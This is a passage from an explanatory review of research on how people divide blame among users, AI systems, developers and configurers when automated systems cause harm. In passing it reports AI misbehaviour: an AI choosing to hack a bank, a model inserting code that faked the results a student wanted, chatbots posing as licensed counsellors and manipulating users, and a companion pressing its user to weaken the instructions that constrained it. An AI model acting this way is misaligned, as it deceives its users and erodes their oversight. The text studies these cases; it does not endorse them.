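Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and the military. People blamed a party more if it had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

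The table sets these results side by side.

| Experiment | Who was in control | Who made a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Primary driver and backup | Backup only | Human and machine blamed about equally for the mistake |
| Awad and colleagues | Primary driver and backup | Both | Human blamed more |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver, human or machine | That driver | Machine blamed slightly more |
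| Avery, cars | AI, then human driver | Often unclear | Human given most of the fault |
| Avery, bail | Judge with an adviser | Arguably both | Judge given more of the fault beside an AI than beside a human |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine acting independently | Varied | Breaking a norm raised blame equally |

When a human and a machine share control and only one makes a mistake, people blame the one that made it. Awad and colleagues and Meier and colleagues both tested this directly. When both the human and the machine make mistakes, people blame the machine less.

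Supervision may explain why Meier and colleagues found no such advantage. In the shared car, one driver always had a duty to correct the other, so people may feel that the human must answer for the machine's mistakes as well as their own. A machine acting independently would not be shielded from blame in this way. People might also see it as more autonomous, which raised blame in the bank-hacking experiments. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments compared a supervised machine with an independent one that made the same mistake.

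Capacity, which in the Path Model means whether the human could have prevented the harm, may also affect blame. The driver's capacity varied across Avery's crash reports, but participants assigned the driver most of the fault in all of them. They may not have realised how hard it is to take over from a machine. People who supervise automation tend to lose concentration, get out of practice and trust the machine too much.

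Avery tested this by giving the bail story to another 80 people and telling half of them about the research on handoffs. The average answer was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it, so the tilt against the judge disappeared. However, the added text said that handoffs set people up to fail, and some participants may have just answered as it suggested. Answers also varied more in the informed group, and Avery suggests that the information led some people to blame the judge more, even though most moved the other way. Whether the same information would reduce the blame placed on a driver is untested.

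If the deployer had switched on the confirmation step in Ruth's office, Ana might have approved the deletion with a click, much as the judge approved the AI's recommendation. Given these results, her colleagues might then have blamed her more and the agent less, even if the agent's message gave her no good way to tell which files it was about to delete.

### The moral crumple zone

Researchers had noticed this pattern in real accidents before psychologists tested it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology.

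The idea builds on Elish and Hwang's (2015) history of the autopilot, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, which describes how newspapers praised early automatic controls for making aircraft foolproof. In 1947 an American military plane flew across the Atlantic under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read books. But pilots remained responsible for accidents even as machines took over more of the flying.

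American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. They also require that a pilot be able to correct an autopilot malfunction safely. While the plane is cruising, the standard assumes that the pilot begins to act just three seconds after recognising the problem, and during an approach to landing, just one second after. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures.

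Courts have faulted pilots both for misusing the autopilot and for not using it. In a 1975 case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The court found the pilot at fault for misusing his instruments and for leaving off the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. Manufacturers have often fared better. In 1962, a court rejected a claim that a crew had accidentally turned off an autopilot function because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer's manual had warned about the risk, and the court treated this warning as a kind of guard.

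Elish and Hwang call the human operator a "liability sponge", but the pilot is not always the one held liable. When an autopilot malfunction threw a plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, an appeal court held that the airline had to prove that the accident had an unknown and unpreventable cause. Manufacturers have also lost cases when there was good evidence of a defect, although a crash usually destroys such evidence. The court cases are therefore better evidence of how manufacturers avoid liability than of how the public blames pilots.

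### Air France Flight 447

Elish uses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 to show how a moral crumple zone can form. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the plane.

A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot can recover by lowering the nose. One of the junior pilots raised it instead, probably in panic. Another pilot tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

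The stall warning then became misleading. The plane would stall at an angle of about 10 degrees, but when the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The plane hit the ocean 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

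French investigators pointed to the frozen sensors, the aircraft's feedback, the pilots' training and the crew's mistakes. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this emphasis on the crew. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. Once it had done so, only the crew could officially have failed. But the automation had also made the crew less prepared, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring aircraft that largely flew themselves.

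Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover when the stall began, but argues that people blamed them too much. This is harder to show than that they were blameless.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. After a technician typed a certain sequence of commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation while indicating that it had not. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because the press learned of the accidents only after months of investigation. If so, operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and they appear to have had a chance to stop it.

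Avery objects that Elish's evidence is anecdotal and that protecting the technology is a poor explanation for what jurors do. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to blame the operator, but a juror has no stake in the manufacturer's reputation. Elish's account may explain which facts reach the public first, and psychology may explain why people with no stake respond to them as they do.

### The prosecution of Uber's backup driver

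In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was responsible for monitoring the car and taking over in an emergency. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

Elish recounts that federal investigators' preliminary report that May found that the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the car detected her but neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez. A car that gives no alert has not really handed over control, so the crash is less like the last-second handoff Avery describes than like the stories by Awad and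 colleagues in which the primary driver and the backup both fail to act.

In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. They said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes probation, the court could reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona's roads.

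The outcome fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted was the one nearest to the crash. But it is weak evidence that prosecutors were biased against Vasquez. If she was watching a show, she was neglecting her main duty, and that may have been easier to prove than a crime by Uber. A criminal court also cannot convict software. Civil courts can make a manufacturer pay even when the driver was careless, as a jury did in a case over Tesla's Autopilot.

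### What cases and experiments can each show

Participants in vignette experiments judge the facts that a researcher gives them, so these experiments could not have revealed that the stall warning on Flight 447 discouraged the right response, or that Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency brakes. After a real accident, the facts emerge gradually, and people with an interest in the outcome help to decide which come out first. In Tempe, the public saw a video of Vasquez looking down two months before it learned about the brakes. Blame after a real accident can also lead to a court case, whereas a participant's blame rating has no legal consequences.

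Nobody can know how prosecutors would have treated Vasquez if a human colleague had been driving and had failed to brake. In their experiments, Awad and colleagues could make this kind of comparison by replacing the machine with a human and leaving the rest of the story unchanged. A useful next experiment would give mock jurors the evidence from Tempe in the order it became public, and tell half of them that the primary driver was a person.

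## Do users blame the machine or themselves when their own work goes wrong?

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge strangers. Users whose own work has gone wrong have a reason to be less impartial. Psychologists would expect them to show self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on others or on circumstances. This bias protects people's self-esteem and sometimes their reputation. A machine seems an easy target because it has no feelings or job to protect.

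People who blame a machine may be right, so researchers often look for self-serving bias by comparing success with failure. People who claim credit when a task goes well but reject blame when the same task goes badly are probably protecting themselves. Studies that make this comparison have found less bias than one might expect, but many are small or ask people only to imagine failing.

### Office assistants and a treasure hunt

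In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) cite Moon and Nass's *Are computers scapegoats?* (1998) for the claim that people tend to blame computers for their own mistakes. They tested a version of this claim on Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paper clip or other character that gave advice in programs such as Word and Excel.

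Thirty students imagined four situations at work. In two, they typed keywords into the help menu to find out how to stop a table breaking across pages, and the assistant either found the answer or did not. In the other two, the assistant interrupted a difficult spreadsheet task with a tip about keyboard shortcuts, and the tip either saved them time or made them lose their place. The students named the main cause of each outcome and rated who was responsible, from 1 (totally the agent) to 7 (totally me).

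Self-serving bias should produce higher ratings after success than after failure. The students' ratings after success were 0.40 points lower for the keyword search and 0.27 points higher for the interruption, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The table groups the causes the students named.

| Situation | Themselves | The assistant | The help menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| They searched and succeeded | 48% | 37% | 15% |
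| They searched and failed | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| It interrupted and helped | 25% | 75% | – |
| It interrupted and did not help | 20% | 80% | – |

Whom the students held responsible depended much more on who had started the exchange than on how it ended. Serenko and Cocosila concluded that people hold an assistant more responsible when it acts with more autonomy. But the students may simply have picked the most likely cause in each story, since a user who types keywords can choose bad ones, and an assistant that interrupts someone causes the distraction by itself.

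*Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007) reports a larger experiment with 202 Office users. They showed no general self-serving bias either, and they blamed assistants more for failures when the assistants had more autonomy. The autonomy finding fits the bank-hacking experiments, in which participants blamed an AI more when it had chosen the method.

About half of the thirty students had been in situations like those they read about, but none failed at anything during the study. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) gave 31 students a real task, which was to find three hidden treasures as fast as possible using a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers told each student that they had ranked either first or 68th out of 74 players. The rankings were invented, but the students seem to have believed them, since those in the losing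 group rated their own performance much lower.

Losing had no significant overall effect on how the students saw the app's part or their own. The effect on their own part came close to significance (p = 0.06), and the study was so small that it could easily have missed a real difference. The questions were also poor measures of blame. Students rated whether the app "deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they had felt in control of the game, but someone could feel in control and still think the app had sent them the wrong way.

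Jia and colleagues found that the result depended on how sociable the students were. Less sociable students felt less in control after losing than after winning, which looks self-serving. But they also saw less intention in the app after losing, whereas people trying to blame the app should have seen more. Among the more sociable students, the outcome had a smaller or opposite effect. Each group had only about fifteen people, so these patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

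A much larger laboratory study, *Attributions of responsibility toward computing technology*, had 391 people work with a real computer. Participants held the computer more responsible when its interface had more social cues. The study varied the interface but not the outcome, so it cannot show whether people avoided blaming themselves after a failure.

The clearest self-serving pattern comes from experiments with service robots. Users took credit when the service went well but blamed the firm, not the robot, when the robot failed. This differs from failing at one's own work, because a hotel guest has usually done little that could spoil the service, and the firm chose the robot.

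### An AI partner instead of a human one

None of these studies replaced the machine with a person, so they cannot show whether people treat a machine differently from a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues made that comparison in four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. The fourth was the experiment with Jo and the bank's loan team described earlier.

The others used similar stories, and none of the stories indicated which team member was at fault. In the table, a higher number again means that participants gave more responsibility to the human who appeared in both versions. In some experiments, that human was the participant.

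| Experiment | Participants | Whom they judged | The team's mistake | AI partner | Human partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | An employee | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 602 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
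| 4 | 601 | Jo | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 601 | Themselves | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For the falsified finances, Nyilasy and colleagues give a gap of 14.2 points in their summary table, but the means in their text differ by 13.2. The smaller figure fits the overall effect that they report for that experiment.)

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. Those who imagined a human colleague rated their own responsibility between 41 and 48, a little below the middle of the scale, as self-serving bias predicts. Those who imagined an AI partner rated it between 48 and 59. The seriousness of the mistake made no reliable difference. The increase was about as large for a filing error that made colleagues work overtime as for falsifying clients' finances.

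Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. In the falsification story, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around the average) was 10.8 with a human partner and 22.7 with an AI. Most participants divided responsibility fairly evenly between two humans. When the team included an AI, many put much more responsibility on the human, but some probably put most of it on the AI.

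### Why people might take responsibility from an AI

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. People may see the human as the one who had a choice, because they see an AI at work as following instructions within limits set by others, while its human partner can question or overrule it.

In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to compare the two team members' autonomy. They placed the human at about 70 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and at about 53 when the partner was another human. Participants who saw the human as more autonomous also tended to hold that person more responsible. On average, they held the human 12.2 points more responsible when the partner was an AI. Statistically, perceived autonomy could account for 5.3 of those points, leaving 6.8 to be explained by something else.

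This analysis doesn't show that perceived autonomy caused the judgements. Participants rated responsibility before autonomy, so those who had just held the employee mostly responsible may have rated the employee's autonomy higher to be consistent. An experiment could settle this by telling some participants that the AI could approve loans by itself and others that it could only recommend them. Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking study varied its AI's freedom in this way.

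The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that working beside an AI threatens people's self-worth, so they claim responsibility to show that they still matter. In the third experiment, an AI partner did not make participants feel significantly more threatened than a human partner did, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The fourth experiment tested the second explanation, mind perception. Participants saw less mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but this did not explain why they gave the human more responsibility.

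Nyilasy and colleagues say that the effect is strong enough to override self-serving bias. Their experiments tested this only weakly, though, because participants faced no consequences for taking responsibility for an imagined mistake. All the stories were set in a bank, and the researchers did not preregister the experiments (publish their analysis plans before collecting the data). The results are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but that consistency is weaker evidence of how people behave after a real mistake.

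### Taking more responsibility while still blaming the AI

These results are compatible with the bank-hacking story, in which participants blamed the AI more than its user. A person can accept more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague and still think the AI is more responsible than they are. In the first loan experiment, participants with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 47.8, slightly below the middle of the scale.

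The stories also gave participants different information. In the bank-hacking story, they knew the AI had chosen to commit a crime its user had not asked for. In the loan stories, they had to guess who was at fault, and many apparently assumed the human was in charge. Nyilasy and colleagues expect their effect to weaken or reverse when an AI has broad authority or when rules leave the human little choice. Ruth's agent had that kind of authority when it decided which files to delete, so Ana might well put more of the blame on it than a loan officer would put on a program that recommends loans.

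### Do people judge themselves more gently?

Another test of self-serving bias is whether people excuse themselves for something they would condemn in a stranger. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner had selected its "Assertive" driving mode, and the car hit a pedestrian. Participants rated how bad the owner should feel and how much blame the owner deserved, on scales from −50 (worst) to 50 (best).

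The average was −32.6 for themselves and −36.0 for Alex. This difference is statistically reliable but small, and participants still judged themselves harshly. They also rated the car's ability to sense and act higher when it was theirs (3.9 out of 7) than when it was Alex's (3.5). Dong and Bocian treat this rating as a stand-in for the car's responsibility, but it is an indirect measure, since one of the questions was how well the car could "feel what is happening around it". In their second study they varied the AI's responsibility directly, and they concluded from both studies that people give an AI more responsibility for their own wrongs than for other people's.

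These stories involved an AI whether participants judged themselves or others, so the results don't show whether an AI is an especially useful excuse. The fourth loan experiment varied both the partner and the person being judged. Participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged Jo, but the gap was about the same whether the partner was an AI or a colleague, so the AI was no more useful as an excuse.

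In *My Fault, Not AI's Fault*, Du, Lins and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 466 participants about employees who use generative AI. Participants held mainly themselves accountable after both success and failure, though they gave other parties a share. Accountability is not quite the same as blame, since an employee may accept that they have to answer for a report with their name on it and still think the AI made the mistake.

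People may also tell a customer something different from what they would tell a researcher in private. A human service agent facing an angry customer has a practical reason to blame the chatbot, which a study participant lacks. In *AI as A Scapegoat*, Chen, Yang and Fu (2025) are studying how this blame-shifting affects customers' evaluations and purchases, using data from a Chinese company that put a chatbot on the shopping platform Taobao.

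### Blaming the prompt

With a language model, users can also blame the way they asked. The students who imagined a failed search with the Office Assistant often blamed their own weak skills. A prompt gives users even more room to blame themselves, because almost any request could have been clearer, and a user who looks for a flaw in a failed prompt will probably find one.

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people, most of whom were not AI experts, and showed them seven invented conversations in which ChatGPT behaved badly. In one, it planned a holiday in Hawaii that included a hotel inside a volcano. In another, it insulted a user who had asked for encouragement after a rough day. Participants faulted the AI, but they also faulted the user in all seven conversations. They asked why the user had kept arguing with ChatGPT instead of closing it or trying another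 model.

More experienced participants often blamed poor prompting. One said the user "did not give clear parameters". Earlier in the interviews, when Banks asked how AI could be bad, 17 of the 28 participants mentioned the ways people use it, such as relying on it for objective truth, and one of them called this "a people problem".

Many of Banks's participants seemed to think that users have an obligation to prevent such failures, which is one of the Path Model's conditions for blame. They expected users to know what an AI can and cannot do, and to stop when it goes wrong. They blamed the user and the programmer least when the AI advised someone to fill a paper with chaos and contradictions. Some participants thought the AI must be broken or hacked, which a better prompt would not obviously fix.

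The interviews are better evidence of how people judge other users than of how they judge themselves. Participants read someone else's conversation already knowing it had ended badly, which makes flaws in a prompt easier to spot. The sample was small and leaned liberal, and Banks was the only person who analysed the interviews.

### Real failures with real language models

Very few studies have people work with a real language model, experience a real failure and then say who was to blame. Even for automation more generally, Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, expected their planned experiment with a simulated self-driving car to be one of the few to study actual users doing real tasks. Research on people's own failures with language models consists mostly of interviews and surveys, which tend to ask how people coped rather than whom they blamed.

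*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used language models. Thirty-five students mentioned made-up output, and 31 said that models had misunderstood them. The most common practical response was to rephrase the request, which 32 students did. Thirty-one checked the answers elsewhere, 25 said they had lost trust, and 22 had stopped using the models for some tasks.

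One doctoral student spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to carry out a complicated step in a statistical analysis, then learned the step from documentation and videos in half an hour. "I could not prompt the AI because I did not understand the concept," the student explained. Soon afterwards, a graph stopped responding to changes in the data, and the student found that the AI had inserted a function that generated the results the student would probably want.

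The student blamed themselves for the first failure, or at least judged that their own ignorance had caused it. The second failure was much more clearly the AI's doing, since the student had not asked for fake results. Yet the student again drew a lesson about their own habits, and worried about losing skills their job required. They also cut back on using the AI, so self-criticism did not rule out distrust of the machine.

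Another student asked for a recipe that used only the ingredients at home, and the model included other ingredients three times in a row. The student wrote more precise requests, was sometimes rude to it, and in the end "got the hang of it". Rewriting a prompt doesn't necessarily mean that users blame themselves for the first one, just as people can press a lift button twice without thinking they pressed it badly the first time. Viana and colleagues see the rewriting as unpaid work that the tool's failures impose on its users. They did not ask the students to divide blame, so we can't infer how many blamed themselves from the number who tried again.

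Frustration is equally hard to interpret. *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports a survey of 62 people. About a fifth said they lost motivation when a language model failed to give them the right answer. Some gave up on the model or the task. A programmer annoyed after an hour of bad suggestions may be annoyed with the model, with themselves or about the lost time.

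### Are users right to blame their prompts?

Users who blame their own input are partly right. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied people working through problems with a language model over several exchanges. When their first answers were worse, the model's advice was worse too, apparently because it repeated or built on their reasoning instead of correcting it. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy.

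The researchers also taught people about AI and how to write prompts. This made the advice significantly better because the model copied users' wrong answers less often, but users' errors still carried over into the advice. Better prompting can therefore prevent some failures, and a user who knows this and still writes a careless prompt is partly to blame. The remaining failures come from how the model responds to a mistaken user, which developers are better able to change.

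A user can also cause a bad answer without deserving blame for it. People often ask for help because they don't know enough to solve a problem alone, and those who understand the problem least are the least able to notice that the model is repeating their mistake. The doctoral student could not have written the right prompt without first learning the step that the AI was supposed to handle. If users in this position blame themselves, they may be less likely to complain about the model or rate it poorly. Users who set up their own agents can blame themselves for their choice of settings as well as their prompts.

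## How much blame reaches the people who built or configured the system?

Most people who give an AI agent a task are using settings that a company or colleague chose, often months earlier. Whoever chose the settings can be blamed only if someone works out what they did, and an ordinary conversation with the agent reveals very little about that.

### What a configurer controls

The configurer writes the system prompt, which contains instructions for the model, such as which topics to avoid or what tone to take. The configurer also chooses the agent's tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and sets permissions, which limit what the agent can do with them. Tom granted a permission when he let the agent delete files. Defaults are the settings that apply unless someone changes them, as when the deployer shipped the agent with its confirmation step switched off.

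Several parties can write instructions for the same model. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) describe a chain of command. The developer's core rules come first, and nobody further down can override them. A deployer can add its own instructions within those rules. Some products also let users write standing instructions, which rank lowest.

Ana would see almost none of this. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell the model not to reveal them, partly for good reasons, since a published prompt can help people get round safety rules. But users who cannot see the prompt may mistake its effects for traits of the model. A company can also rewrite a prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. When the chatbot Grok produced hate speech in July 2025, its developer, xAI, attributed this to unauthorised changes to the system prompt. People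 who read only Grok's posts could not tell whether the prompt or the model was at fault.

### Limits in code and limits in words

Tom could have withheld the permission to delete. The computer would then have blocked any delete command from the model. He could instead have written "never delete finished surveys" in the system prompt, but this would have worked only if the model followed the instruction and could recognise a finished survey.

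In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) looked for this difference in the code of twelve open-source projects. Four were AI companions, which people use as friends or partners, four were assistants, one served both purposes, and three were components for other agents. The researchers read the code, prompts and settings without running the software, so they could see what the designers had set up but not how the models behaved.

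Many of these agents can message the user unprompted, and the projects differ in how they hold messages back. In Sentient, an assistant, code delays notifications during quiet hours. In GAIA, another assistant, the prompt tells the model to stop without notifying the user if a background task starts by mistake, but no code enforces this. dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for staying silent.

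A user who gets an unwanted message cannot tell which arrangement let it through. In Sentient, the designer's checks would have missed something. In GAIA, the model would have failed to follow its instructions, while dylan-heartbeat might be working as its designer intended. These explanations point to different people, and an investigator would have to read the code to choose between them. Feng and colleagues want designers to show users which limits the code enforces and which are only instructions. That would make it easier to trace a failure to someone's decision, although nobody has tested whether it would change whom users blame.

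### What people infer from a conversation

People form opinions about who is responsible for a chatbot's behavior even when they see only the conversation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 34 people, most of them young, about eleven invented exchanges in which a chatbot manipulated a user. Participants compared each manipulative reply with a neutral one and said who was responsible for the manipulation.

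When the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. In another exchange, the chatbot produced a list of academic references that looked made up, and 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. Six held the user responsible in an exchange about excessive flattery, and one of them complained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

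Participants seem to have worked backwards from the behaviour to its likely source. A fake counselling licence looks like something a company decided on, and one participant thought the company had done it intentionally. Made-up references look more like a familiar weakness of language models. Either inference could be wrong. A model can output a false qualification without being instructed to, and a company can reduce made-up references through training or by giving the model a search tool. Disclaimers also made blame harder to assign, and one participant thought a warning about possible errors put the company in "a grey area".

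The researchers treated the company and its developers as one party, so we cannot tell whether the 22 participants blamed the firm that trained the model or a firm that might have given it a counsellor's persona. Interviewers also explained the manipulation to participants who had missed it, which may have encouraged those participants to look for someone who had planned it.

### Adding a developer to the story

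Participants in the bank-hacking experiments described earlier could judge only the AI and its user, Brown. Carro and Lagnado later added the AI's developer and gave each of about 160 new participants one of two stories. In one, Brown ordered the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI chose to hack the bank. In this story, the developer had not done enough security testing to discover the danger.

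The table compares the average blame ratings with those from the earlier study, which had no developer.

| Party | Brown ordered the hacking: no developer | With developer | AI chose the hacking: no developer | With developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 87 | 88 | 50 | 36 |
| AI | 47 | 49 | 74 | 68 |
| Developer | – | 78 | – | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories, even though it was only distantly connected to the theft. When the AI had chosen to hack, adding a developer to the story lowered Brown's rating by 13 points and the AI's by 5, though the 5-point drop could easily be due to chance. When Brown had ordered the hacking, neither rating changed much.

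Most of the developer's blame added to the total rather than reducing the blame given to others. In the story where the AI chose to hack, the blame ratings added up to 123 without the developer and 187 with it. If participants had divided a fixed total, the AI's share would probably have fallen as well, and the developer might have seemed to shield the AI from blame.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans in it. The evidence for this is weak. When they tested whether the developer had changed Brown's rating more than the AI's, the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier story also ended with Brown explaining that he wanted money for a political campaign, which the story with the developer left out. Their first study used a story without the campaign, and there Brown scored 45 and the AI 78. Compared with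 those ratings, adding a developer lowered Brown's by 9 points and the AI's by 10.

Brown's lower rating is still surprising, because the new story gave participants an extra reason to blame him. In it, he left the AI unsupervised even though the developer expected users to watch it closely. Participants apparently thought the missing security tests mattered more.

The developer's knowledge affected blame less than the Path Model implies. Participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm when it had found the danger in testing (81 out of 100) than when it had tested too little (62), but they blamed it about equally in both cases. They may have thought that skipping the tests was as bad as ignoring the results, or Brown's criminal order may have drawn attention away from the developer. The study cannot separate these explanations because Brown's conduct and the developer's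 changed together.

The developer had also done something wrong in both stories, so these ratings do not show how people would judge a developer that had tested its AI properly and still could not have predicted the failure. The developer in Ruth's case is roughly in that position.

### Splitting the AI in two

Carro and Lagnado's final study, with another 160 participants, left out the developer. It split the AI into a language model, which turned Brown's request into a plan, and an "agentic tool", which had access to the necessary resources and carried out the plan.

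When Brown asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the language model's at 70. When he ordered the hacking, they blamed the two almost equally (50 and 48) and rated Brown's blame at 93. The first result resembles the earlier finding that, in pairs of humans, people generally saw the one who carried out the act as its main cause.

Splitting the AI into parts also lowered Brown's rating. When he had asked only for money, his rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. This drop was larger than the one from adding the developer, and it involved no new human, so it is evidence against the idea that only another human can reduce a person's blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over all the parts they are shown.

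They also report that participants saw the AI as less of a cause when it was divided into two parts. However, their figure for the divided AI (68.7) is the rating for the language model alone. The tool's rating was 78.4, almost the same as the undivided AI's 79.5.

In Ruth's office, the developer trained the language model and the deployer supplied the software that lets it act on files. If people mainly blame the part that acts, they may blame the deployer more than the developer. This is a guess, because Carro and Lagnado's participants did not learn who had made each part.

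### What the user did and knew

Blame on companies also depends on how involved the user was. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm caused by self-driving vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed the human drivers and soldiers more than people who used a self-driving vehicle or handed their duties to a robot.

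As the humans became less involved, participants blamed them less and blamed the manufacturers and the technology company's executives more. Blame shifted in the same way when the humans did not know about the programming that had led to the harm. This fits the Path Model, since the humans had less chance of foreseeing the harm.

The pattern held whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total among them, so the choice of scale does not explain it.

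The developer in Carro and Lagnado's study does not fit this pattern well. Participants blamed Brown 51 points less when he asked only for money than when he ordered the hacking, but they blamed the developer only 4 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. The developer's rating was already close to 80, which left little room for an increase, and its conduct also differed between the stories.

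McManus and colleagues' results suggest that people would blame Ana less, and someone else more, if she didn't know that the agent could delete files permanently. The results give little guidance on whether that would be Tom or the two companies, because the other parties people could blame in the experiments were manufacturers and executives, and Tom, a colleague who looks after the computers, is not much like either.

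### People who configure their own agents

Ignorance cannot explain how people judge an agent they set up themselves. Feng and colleagues read code and also interviewed ten users who had built or modified their own AI companions.

One user had programmed her AI companion to wake up at set times. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, the companion looked up the school's website, which moved her. She knew she had arranged the wake-up, but she thought the companion had chosen the rest itself, saying that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

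Her distinction fits how many of these systems work. A timer or other rule gives the model an occasion to act, and the model decides what to do with it. In the bank-hacking experiments, too, people blamed the AI more when it had chosen the method. Feng and colleagues worry that users will see a result as the agent's own decision even though developers, users and the model all contributed to it.

The user in this example was giving her companion credit for something kind. She might have been slower to call the search his own decision if it had caused her trouble. Another participant felt hurt when her companion forgot things or misunderstood her, but she blamed the engineering and said, "He himself isn't like that." Some users may therefore credit a companion for its good choices and blame the technology for its bad ones, which is the opposite of making the companion a scapegoat. This is only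 a possibility, because the researchers did not ask participants to divide blame.

Failures led some users to change their settings. One participant restricted her companion to reading files after it altered files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. Feng and colleagues say that enforced limits tended to appear only after something had gone wrong, but hers is the only clear case they describe. Other participants imposed limits in advance. One required her companion to ask before spending money, and another checked which permissions a tool needed before discussing it with her companion.

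A tightened permission is also ambiguous evidence of blame. The participant with the damaged files may have tightened hers because she thought her original setting was careless, because she no longer trusted the companion, or simply because she didn't want it to happen again.

An agent can also influence its own configuration, which makes it harder to separate the configurer's blame from the agent's. One participant deleted much of her system prompt at her companion's "strong suggestion", after it complained that the prompt was too controlling. If the shorter prompt later led to harm, she could say that the agent had asked for the change, and critics could reply that she could have refused.

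These ten users are a poor guide to how Tom would see his own role. All were women aged 19 to 37 recruited through one social media platform. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and the researchers did not check their accounts of how they had set up the software. Someone who configures an office agent has less reason to think of it as a person and may have to explain the settings to an employer.

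### Credit and blame for a personalised model

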